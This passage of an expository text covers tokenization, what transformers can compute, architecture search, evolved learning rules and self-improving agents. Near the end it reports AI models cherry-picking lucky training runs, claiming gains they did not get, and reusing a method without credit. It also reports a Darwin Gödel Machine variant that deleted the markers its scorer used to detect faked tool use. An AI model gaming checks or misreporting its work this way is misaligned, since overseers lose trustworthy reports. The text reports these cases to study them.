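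|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 79 |
| e + s | 9 | es | 70 |
| es + t | 9 | est | 61 |
| l + o | 7 | lo | 54 |
| lo + w | 7 | low | 47 |
| n + e | 6 | ne | 41 |
| ne + w | 6 | new | 35 |
| new + est | 6 | newest | 29 |

The vocabulary has grown from 10 letters to 17 symbols. The tokenizer splits an unfamiliar word by applying the merges in the same order. For example, "lowest", which never occurred in the text, becomes "low" and "est".

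Byte-pair encoding is a simple form of library learning. Each merge is an explicit definition that shortens the text, and later merges build on earlier ones. Unlike DreamCoder's library, the vocabulary normally stays the same during training. Merging by frequency also captures word structure only crudely. "Newer" is split into "new", "e" and "r", while "newest" is a single token that doesn't show it contains "new". The model has to learn the connection from the contexts in which the two words appear.

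Many current tokenizers start from the 256 possible bytes instead of letters. Bytes can encode any text, so these tokenizers don't limit what a model can write, but they do affect how many tokens a text takes and how much of its structure the model has to rediscover.

### Where to cut a number

Cutting 1234567 into groups of three from the left gives 123|456|7. Cutting it from the right gives 1|234|567, which is where people put the commas. With cuts from the left, a digit's place in its token depends on the length of the number. The last digit of 1234567 is a token by itself, while the last digit of 123456 is the end of the token 456. This matters in addition:

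```
cut from the left        cut from the right
   830|208|0                 8|302|080
 + 352|945|6               + 3|529|456
 = 118|315|36             = 11|831|536
```

On the right, each token in the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it. On the left, the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, so its tokens don't line up with theirs.

In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested OpenAI models from March 2023, whose tokenizer split numbers into three-digit tokens starting from the left. Adding commas to the numbers made it split them from the right instead. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the familiarity of commas doesn't explain the gain. Separators that grouped the digits from the left didn't help. When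 the answer was longer than both numbers being added, GPT-3.5 without separators was right only 8.25% of the time. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth digit, which starts the second token, wrong.

These results are now out of date. Even those models did nearly as well when they first rewrote the problem with commas as when they were given it with commas. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that two Llama 3 models, which also have tokens for multi-digit numbers, got every simple addition right. Internally, they processed the digits separately, so they had learned a structure that was not visible in their tokens.

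Developers still disagree about the best way to cut numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have tokens for numbers of up to three digits. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that cuts from the right, citing Singh and Strouse. (Its developers had to replace their first cutting rule, which took minutes on some documents with very long strings of digits.)

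Tokens also determine how training corrects a model. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained small transformers on sums such as 347 + 231 = 578, with either one token per number or one per digit. It changed the input and output tokens separately and found that the effect on performance came mainly from the output. A model that writes 578 as three tokens gets a separate correction for each digit, while a model that writes it as one token gets a single correction for the whole number.

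### Comparing tokenizers fairly

Researchers isolate the tokenizer's effect by training models that differ only in their tokenizer. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) released 14 such models in *TokSuite*, all with the same architecture, data, training budget and starting weights. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers 123 models and 54 tokenizers. Changing the tokenizer affected every language's score more than changing the random starting weights did. The effect tended to be larger for languages with less training data, and the best tokenizer varied by language.

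That study measured bits per byte, the description length that Talkie's developers used to measure surprise. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this measure favours some tokenizers before a model has learned anything:

```
bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token
```

An untrained model that treats V tokens as equally likely needs log₂ V bits to encode each one. With 256 single-byte tokens, that is 8 bits per byte. With 65,536 tokens that average four bytes each, it is 16 bits per token, or 4 bits per byte. The second description is half as long even though neither model has been trained, so the tokenizer is part of the reference machine.

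Schaeffer and Koyejo found that an untrained model's score is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens for English web text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. They also found that, among 85 trained models with the same layers and training documents but different tokenizers, bits per byte hardly predicted results on tests of grammar, mathematics and programming, with correlations between +0.02 and −0.30. The multilingual study is therefore good evidence that tokenizers affect description length in every language, but weaker evidence that they affect what the models can do.

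### Learning where to cut

A model can avoid the tokenizer by reading bytes directly, but this makes the input sequence several times longer. A standard transformer compares each position with all the earlier ones, so a sequence four times as long needs about 16 times as many comparisons. Many byte-level designs therefore group bytes into chunks and run the main part of the network on the chunks.

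*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) sorts these designs by how they place the boundaries. The simplest makes every chunk the same size, which often cuts words in awkward places. The Byte Latent Transformer places boundaries where the next byte is hard for a byte-level model to predict. According to *SOMBRERO* (2026), developers train this model separately. The next letter after "tokeniz", for example, is easy to predict, but the word after "tokenizer" is not, so a boundary between the words is more likely. In H-Net, a routing module chooses the boundaries and is trained together with the rest of the network.

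Researchers have continued to develop both models that group bytes into chunks and models that process each byte separately. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) describes a model in which an encoder reads the bytes, a boundary predictor gives each byte a probability of ending a chunk, a language model works on the chunks, and a decoder turns the results back into bytes. *Byte Language Models* (2026) describes transformers that keep every byte separate through all their layers, and examines how best to distribute the computation.

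These designs replace a fixed list of tokens with other fixed choices. The Byte Latent Transformer gets its boundaries from a model that the main network's training doesn't change. H-Net can change its boundaries as it learns, but people decided that it would divide text into chunks and designed the module that does this. The bytes also follow a standard that people designed, in which an English letter usually takes one byte and most Hindi and Chinese characters take three. Still, learned boundaries can depend on context and on what helps the model predict, whereas byte-pair encoding uses only frequency.

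### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, and a small network then processes the result. Each layer handles all positions at the same time, so one pass has the same number of sequential steps whether the input has 10 tokens or 10,000.

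In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) compare transformers with electronic circuits that have a fixed number of stages. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and "majority" gates, which check whether more than half of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the size of the input. The problems such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer can't solve anything outside TC⁰ in one pass. Adding two numbers and deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s are both in TC⁰.

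Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone reads out a long list of swaps. Following the ball one swap at a time is easy, because you only have to remember which cup it is under. But most complexity theorists expect that no circuit with a fixed number of stages can track the ball for lists of every length.

More layers raise the limit. A network could combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combine those in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds would handle 1,024 swaps, but the network would need another round each time the list doubled. The toy language without recursion had the same kind of limit on `length`.

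Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, removes the cap. The model writes the ball's position after each swap, so each pass has to deal with only one swap. The same layers run as many times as necessary, much as recursion let the toy language reuse a definition. How much this adds depends on the number of steps, according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024):

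| Steps written for an input of length n | What some transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | Probably still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Anything that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as following the ball |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

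More generally, a language model that writes r steps can compute anything that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, can compute in r steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) also quotes an upper limit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the model can compute no more than a Turing machine can in r² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. What a language model can compute therefore depends on how much it can write before answering.

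An architecture limits what a model can compute, and training may not find everything within those limits. For example, a transformer can in principle tell in a single pass whether a string has an odd number of 1s, but transformers trained on short strings generally fail to do this on longer ones.

### Programs that suit a transformer

*Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers do. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues restricted RASP to operations they expected a transformer to learn easily, and called the result RASP-L. A RASP-L program can apply one function to every token. It can also select earlier positions that meet a condition and take the average, minimum or maximum of the values there. It can compare positions or move to the next one, but it can't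 do other arithmetic with them, and it has no loops.

"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rules out any shorter program that fails on long inputs.

Counting has a suitable program. Given "start 2 5 >", the model should write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then "end". In plain words, the rule for the next token is:

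```
a, b = the two numbers after the latest "start"
x    = the last token so far
if x is ">"   write a
if x is b     write "end"
otherwise     write x + 1
```

The counting rule uses only a few positions in the sequence, however long the count is. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers on counts of up to 50 numbers, and the models could then complete counts of 100 numbers almost perfectly. The choice of tokens helped, because each number from 0 to 155 had its own token and the training counts could start anywhere in that range. The models could therefore learn every "plus one" step from short examples.

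Parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s, has no known short RASP-L program. The natural method keeps a running answer and flips it at every 1, but that requires a loop. The alternative is to count the 1s and check whether the total is even.

C-RASP, a more precisely defined relative of RASP-L, makes it possible to prove that this second method fails too. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet a condition, add and subtract counts, and compare them. Checking for a majority of 1s takes a single comparison:

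```
count(1) > count(0)
```

A C-RASP program with no information about positions can't compute parity, even for strings made only of 1s. As the string gets longer, every count in the program eventually stays constant or grows at a steady rate, so the result of any comparison between counts eventually stops changing. The program has a fixed number of comparisons, so its answer also stops changing, while the correct answer alternates with each added 1. Marking every second position would solve this case, but Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that even with such marks, C-RASP can't express parity for strings that also contain 0s.

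With a cap of 2k on the number of 1s, parity does have a program:

```
count(1) = 0  or  count(1) = 2  or  ...  or  count(1) = 2k
```

The formula for capped parity grows linearly with k, whereas the test `count(1) > k` is a single comparison in which k takes only about log₂ k binary digits to write. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for two restricted versions of C-RASP that include both formulas, the number of examples needed grows at most exponentially with the length of the formula. Capped parity might therefore need a number of examples exponential in k, while the threshold test needs only a polynomial number. The proof gives an upper limit, so parity could still be easier than this. In experiments, transformers failed to generalize on parity even with at most 50 1s, but did almost perfectly on the threshold test.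 C-RASP can express both tasks, so the difference in description length explains this result better than expressibility does.

### How far the prediction holds

Huang and colleagues proved part of the conjecture for an idealized learner. The learner finds a transformer that is correct on every input up to half of some maximum length, while keeping a measure of the network's complexity close to the minimum. If the task has a C-RASP program and the maximum length is large enough, the transformer is also correct on every input up to the maximum. The theorem doesn't give the length at which this starts, and ordinary training may not behave like the idealized learner.

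The case for using C-RASP to predict when real transformers generalize to longer strings rests on experiments. Huang and colleagues took 17 simple string patterns, found C-RASP programs for 13, and proved that the other four had none. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers generalized on the 13 patterns with programs and failed on the other four.

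Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found a procedure that decides, for any pattern a machine with fixed memory can check, whether a C-RASP program exists. They tested its predictions on 125 patterns, training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for patterns with a program and fell quickly for the rest. A program exists for strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", but not for the very similar pattern built from "ab" and "aabb". For each pattern, the researchers chose the best of many network sizes and plotted the best successful run, so the results show what a well-tuned small transformer can learn rather than what a typical one does.

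The conjecture also predicts which changes to a task will help. Zhou and colleagues labelled every digit of a parity problem and had the model write a running answer after the label of each 1. A short program could then compute each step, and most models trained on strings of more than 35 digits solved strings of 50. Transformers could already find the most common item in a list without intermediate steps, and they did worse when they had to write steps that needed a longer program.

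Changing the architecture can also help. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes networks that run the same layers as many times as a problem requires. This improved generalization on tasks such as parity, addition and copying.

A short program doesn't guarantee that a task is easy to learn, as *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) points out. The paper also predicts that some ordinary transformers can learn parity for whole strings, although RASP-L has no short program for it.

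Transformers are well suited to counting, comparing and looking things up, much as LISP suited the elementary mathematics that AM explored. They learn solutions built from these operations much more readily than they learn to compute parity.

### Whether different architectures learn the same features

The choice of architecture would matter less if the training data largely determined which features a network learns. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that more capable models represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from images and others from text. One way to test it is to give two models the same inputs and compare which inputs each model treats as most alike. If four of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the overlap is 40%.

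*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) criticises this evidence. Larger models can get higher similarity scores for statistical reasons, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. For example, they have more layers, so the best match between any two layers is more likely to be high by chance. The critique corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled inputs. After the correction, larger models still agreed more about which inputs were neighbours, but the trend in the overall arrangement of inputs mostly disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove this trend when researchers apply it to the best match across layers. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

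Models in these comparisons often differ in their training data as well as their architecture. A more direct test is to compare transformers with Mamba, which reads text in order and keeps a fixed-size memory. *Towards Universality* (2024) reports that the two learn many similar features. They also develop similar circuits for continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, although Mamba's version has an "off-by-one" difference.

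*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that 99.98% of 12,288 features in a small Mamba model closely match a feature in a small transformer. The reported scores are weak evidence that the features are the same. Each pair's score was the number of tokens on which both features were active, divided by the number on which at least one was. Any score above 0.35 counted as a close match, and the highest was 0.41. Two features each active on 100 tokens would score about 0.41 if they shared 58 of them. Each Mamba feature also had 32,768 possible matches, so some overlap would occur by chance.

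Even if architectures learn similar features from ordinary text, they may differ in what they can do with them. Huang and colleagues note that LSTMs, an older type of network that updates a memory after reading each symbol, generalized well on all 17 string patterns in earlier experiments. Transformers failed on four of them. An LSTM can keep a running answer to the parity problem in its memory, while a transformer has to write it down.

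## Objectives and learning rules, and attempts to let systems change them

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can learn different features if their training penalizes different mistakes. The objective is the number that training is meant to reduce or increase, and the learning rule is the procedure that uses this number to change the weights. People usually choose both before training starts.

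Most language models train on two objectives in turn. In pretraining, the penalty for each token is −log₂ P(token), so a feature helps to the extent that it makes text easier to predict. In reinforcement learning, the reward often depends on a checker's score for a whole answer, and a feature then helps only if it changes something the checker measures.

### One hidden unit under two objectives

In an invented collection of texts, each text is about a true or false claim and is written in English or French, with all four combinations equally common. A network reads the claim and predicts the next ten symbols. The language determines the first nine, and the truth of the claim determines the tenth, which is a tick or a cross.

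Let s be +1 for English and −1 for French, and let d be +1 for true and −1 for false. The network has a single hidden unit to carry this information:

```
h = a × s + b × d,     with a² + b² = 1
```

The network predicts each symbol, coded as +1 or −1, by multiplying h by a weight. With the best possible weight, the average squared error is 1 − a² for a symbol that depends on the language and 1 − b² for the one that depends on the truth. The totals are:

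```
all ten symbols:       9 × (1 − a²) + (1 − b²)  =  9b² + a²
last symbol only:      1 − b²                   =  a²
```

| What the unit detects | Error on all ten symbols | Error on the last symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Language (a = 1, b = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| An even mixture | 5 | 0.5 |
| Truth (a = 0, b = 1) | 9 | 0 |

The hidden unit becomes a language detector if training counts errors on all ten symbols, as next-token prediction does, but a truth detector if training counts only errors on the last symbol, as a checker of final answers would. With a second hidden unit, the network could detect both and reduce the error over all ten symbols to zero. Counting only the last symbol would still not train extra units to detect the language.

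In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The company rewarded it for correct answers and the right format, and its reasoning began to mix languages. For the next version, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's scores. The earlier model could presumably already tell languages apart, but its rewards didn't depend on whether it kept to one.

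Next-token prediction also gives little weight to some distinctions. Suppose a scientific concept saves ten bits on one document in a million, and each document has 1,000 tokens. The concept then lowers the average penalty by 10^−8 bits per token, so training does very little to make the model learn it. Zahavy describes an extreme case, in which Newton's theory left almost no errors to correct.

The objective affects a network's reach, because it determines which settings of a and b training moves towards. It doesn't change the network's span, since the same settings are available in both cases.

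### Architecture search

In architecture search, a program compares many network designs and keeps the best. A well-known example, *DARTS* (2018), by Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang, designs a "cell", a small block that the network repeats many times. Each cell has four nodes, and each node applies one of seven operations to each of two earlier results. One such operation is a convolution, which detects the same local pattern anywhere in an image.

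The four nodes have 1, 3, 6 and 10 possible pairs of inputs, so the number of cells is

```
1 × 3 × 6 × 10 × 7^8  ≈  1.04 × 10^9
```

The network uses two kinds of cell, which gives about 10^18 designs. Attention isn't one of the seven operations, so the search could not have produced a transformer.

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) point out in *AutoML-Zero* that good designs are so common in such spaces that advanced search methods often do only slightly better than picking designs at random. This is another sign of how much the designers of these spaces contribute.

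### Evolving a learning algorithm from arithmetic

AutoML-Zero started with much less built in, using empty programs and 65 mathematical operations. Real and colleagues chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school and left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. Each program has three parts. `Setup` runs once, `Predict` guesses the answer for an example, and `Learn` receives the right answer and can change the program's memory.

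The search repeatedly picks a few programs at random, copies the best of them, changes the copy, and deletes the oldest program in the population. A change might add or remove an instruction, alter one of an instruction's inputs, or replace all the instructions in one part of the program with random ones.

Real and colleagues first tested the method on data that small neural networks had generated. When they scored programs on a single task, evolution found the right formula for the predictions and wrote that task's weights directly into the program. When they scored programs on as many as 100 tasks with different weights, no fixed set of weights would do, and evolution found a way to learn them. In simplified notation, the program was:

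```
Predict:   hidden = max(0, W · x)
           guess  = hidden · v

Learn:     δ = rate × (label − guess) × step(W · x)
           W = W + (δ × v) ⊗ x
           v = v + δ
```

`step` gives 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and ⊗ multiplies every item in one list by every item in the other. The second line of `Learn` is backpropagation. The last line is only roughly right, since gradient descent would also account for how active each hidden unit was. Changing the objective, while keeping the same operations, produced a learning rule instead of memorized weights.

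People had narrowed this search by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixing the length of each part of the program in advance. Even with similar restrictions, only about one random program in 10^7 could match ordinary linear regression on data suited to that method.

The main experiment removed those restrictions and tested programs on telling apart pairs of image classes, such as two types of object. It ran on 10,000 processes for about five days. The best program reached 84.1% accuracy on the final test, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer neural network and 77.7% for a linear model. It used four techniques that researchers already had versions of: adding noise to its inputs, multiplying inputs together, keeping its weight changes to a standard size, and making predictions with the sum of all its earlier weights.

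The search also adapted to the amount of training allowed. When Real and colleagues started it from a working network and allowed little training time, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrinks over time. With ten times as many passes through the data, only three of 30 did.

Unlike DreamCoder, AutoML-Zero couldn't save a useful piece of code as a function and reuse it. Its programs also couldn't contain loops, so the search had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. Real and colleagues say that the search space could not represent convolution or batch normalization, which standardizes activity across a group of examples. They also fixed the order in which `Predict` and `Learn` ran and how programs were scored.

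### Learning what to predict

In ordinary reinforcement learning, people decide what an agent should learn to predict, usually its future reward. *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2025) leaves part of this choice to a second network. In its system, DiscoRL, the agent's network outputs action probabilities and lists of numbers with no assigned meaning, which serve as predictions. The second network takes in a record of the agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for the action probabilities and predictions. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets.

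Gradient descent also trains the second network, adjusting it so that agents learning from its targets earn more reward. The system therefore learns both the update rule and the meaning of the extra predictions. The researchers found that some of these predictions anticipated large rewards and changes in the agent's own behaviour.

The researchers trained one version on 57 Atari video games. Its average score over the middle half of the results was 13.86, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. This beat every earlier rule, including the one used by MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. The rule also worked well on games not used to discover it, and a version trained on 103 environments did better on some of them.

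DiscoRL can change a lot about how an agent learns, but only within a form that people designed. Every rule it can find sets targets and moves the agent towards them. A conventional method trains the network that sets the targets, and the rewards come from the games.

### Programs that rewrite programs

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, works on ordinary code. A user marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change and supplies a scoring function. Gemini language models propose edits, the function scores the resulting programs, and the best ones go into later prompts as examples. The system can also evolve some of the instructions in its prompts.

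AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also made a piece of code that Google used to train Gemini an average of 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the process that produces its own language models, but its users still had to write the scoring function, and the models it called stayed the same during each search.

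The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies a similar method to a coding agent's own program. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The newer system instead tests each change on benchmarks, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes. It keeps an archive of agents, each consisting of Python code around a language model whose weights never change. An agent from the archive rewrites its own code, and the new version joins the archive after testing. Agents with high scores are more likely to be chosen to produce new versions, though the odds fall as they produce more.

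After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, and from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs.

The archive matters because a mediocre agent may lead to a good one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates an agent by the success of all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement. However, researchers noticed this and changed the rating, not the system itself.

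The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a handwritten step, which it couldn't change, that used test results to decide what the agent should improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction by combining the agent that does the task and the agent that makes improvements into a single program that can edit all of its own code. It used a single program because adding a higher-level one to improve the fixed step would only have created a new fixed step above it. EURISKO, which could define new slots for its own concepts, was an early attempt at something similar.

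The researchers tried this on predicting whether conferences had accepted papers, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. These are the median test scores from five runs:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with its fixed step rewritten by people for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
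| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents that can't edit the improver | 0 | 0.213 |

The agent initially scored zero on paper decisions only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-customized system wasn't statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that a system can replace some human engineering of its improver, but not that it can do better than the engineers.

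There is stronger evidence that the improver itself got better. Zhang and colleagues gave improvers from these runs 50 attempts to build an agent for a new task, one that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver typically made no progress, while the evolved ones made substantial gains. The evolved programs had added tools that are useful for almost any task, such as persistent memory and a record of how earlier versions performed.

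Python can express any computable procedure, so it doesn't limit what hyperagents can compute. The main experiments, however, kept the language models, the tasks, the scoring and the method of choosing parents fixed.

### Can a model invent a better training method?

A language model can now also change another model's weights by training it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out post-training on a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. But running a known training method is easier than inventing one.

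In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a new post-training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen.

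*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning reduces each attempt to a single number, even when the checker also produces an error message. SDPO shows the message to the model, then uses the model's revised predictions as targets for training the same model without the message. The model can therefore learn from failures even when every attempt in a group fails, a case in which methods like GRPO provide no learning signal.

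Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%, and most of that gain seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

Both models also repeated almost identical training runs and reported the luckiest results. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Random variation can raise a reported score without any real improvement, unless a person checks how the score was produced.

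Newer models did better with help from memory. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO, which was probably in its training data, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Even models that knew the method or were given the paper didn't match the original result.

The test covers only one invention, which Epoch chose because it had worked. Epoch didn't give human researchers the same starting point and budget, so nobody knows how many of them would have found something as good as SDPO. The results do show that these models couldn't reliably produce such a method on request.

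### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) obtained a more favourable result in *TasteVal* by testing a narrower skill. A model or a human expert chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Each attempt at one of the eight research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data, could use 40 hours on one H100 chip. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by the 24 human experts they recruited.

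They measured how much computing time it took to reach a given score:

```
compute multiplier = expert's time to reach the score
                     / model's time to reach the same score
```

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) on the seven tasks it agreed to attempt. The leading models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

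Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to classify 540 submissions by originality. Some followed an existing recipe, others combined published components, and a few changed the structure of a component. The model classified none as containing a new component. A search of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs found no new components either.

None of the human experts' submissions included an invention. Of the submissions, 20% followed existing recipes, 72% combined known components and 8% modified one. Good results on these tasks therefore didn't require a new component, and the lack of inventions doesn't show that models are less inventive than people. Efficient tuning and recombination were enough for TasteVal, whereas Epoch's test called for a new method. This difference helps explain how Opus 5.5 could beat the experts on TasteVal while earlier models failed Epoch's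 test.

TasteVal also tested models on four tasks with an unclear objective, withholding the scoring function and the data used to check progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, although with so few tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The models usually built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, but scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly.

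### The test that decides what to keep

For almost every layer that people used to fix in advance, there is now a system that can revise it. Training changes weights, and H-Net also learns where to divide text. AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL find learning rules, while hyperagents rewrite the code that improves them. No system described here does all of this, but the obstacles may be mainly cost and engineering.

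Systems can revise objectives that serve a further end. DiscoRL invents its own prediction targets, and hyperagents write reward functions for robots. In both cases, the new objectives are evaluated using an outside score that the system does not revise. OpenRSI also plans to have agents work against fixed tests in the benchmark it is preparing, which has training runs of up to about 20,000 H100-hours.

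The final test is best kept out of a system's control, because the system may otherwise raise its score without solving the problem. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the goal was to stop agents from pretending to have used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect such pretence, although its instructions forbade removing them.

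Even a perfectly honest system would face this difficulty. To decide whether a new final test is better than the old one, the system needs a standard for comparing them, and that standard then becomes the final test. A system could change its standards without comparing them, but it would have no grounds for calling the result an improvement.

People revise their tests using a broader sense of what is worth doing, and researchers have started to measure whether models have it too. TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, tests whether a model can pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, so even people share this sense only in part.
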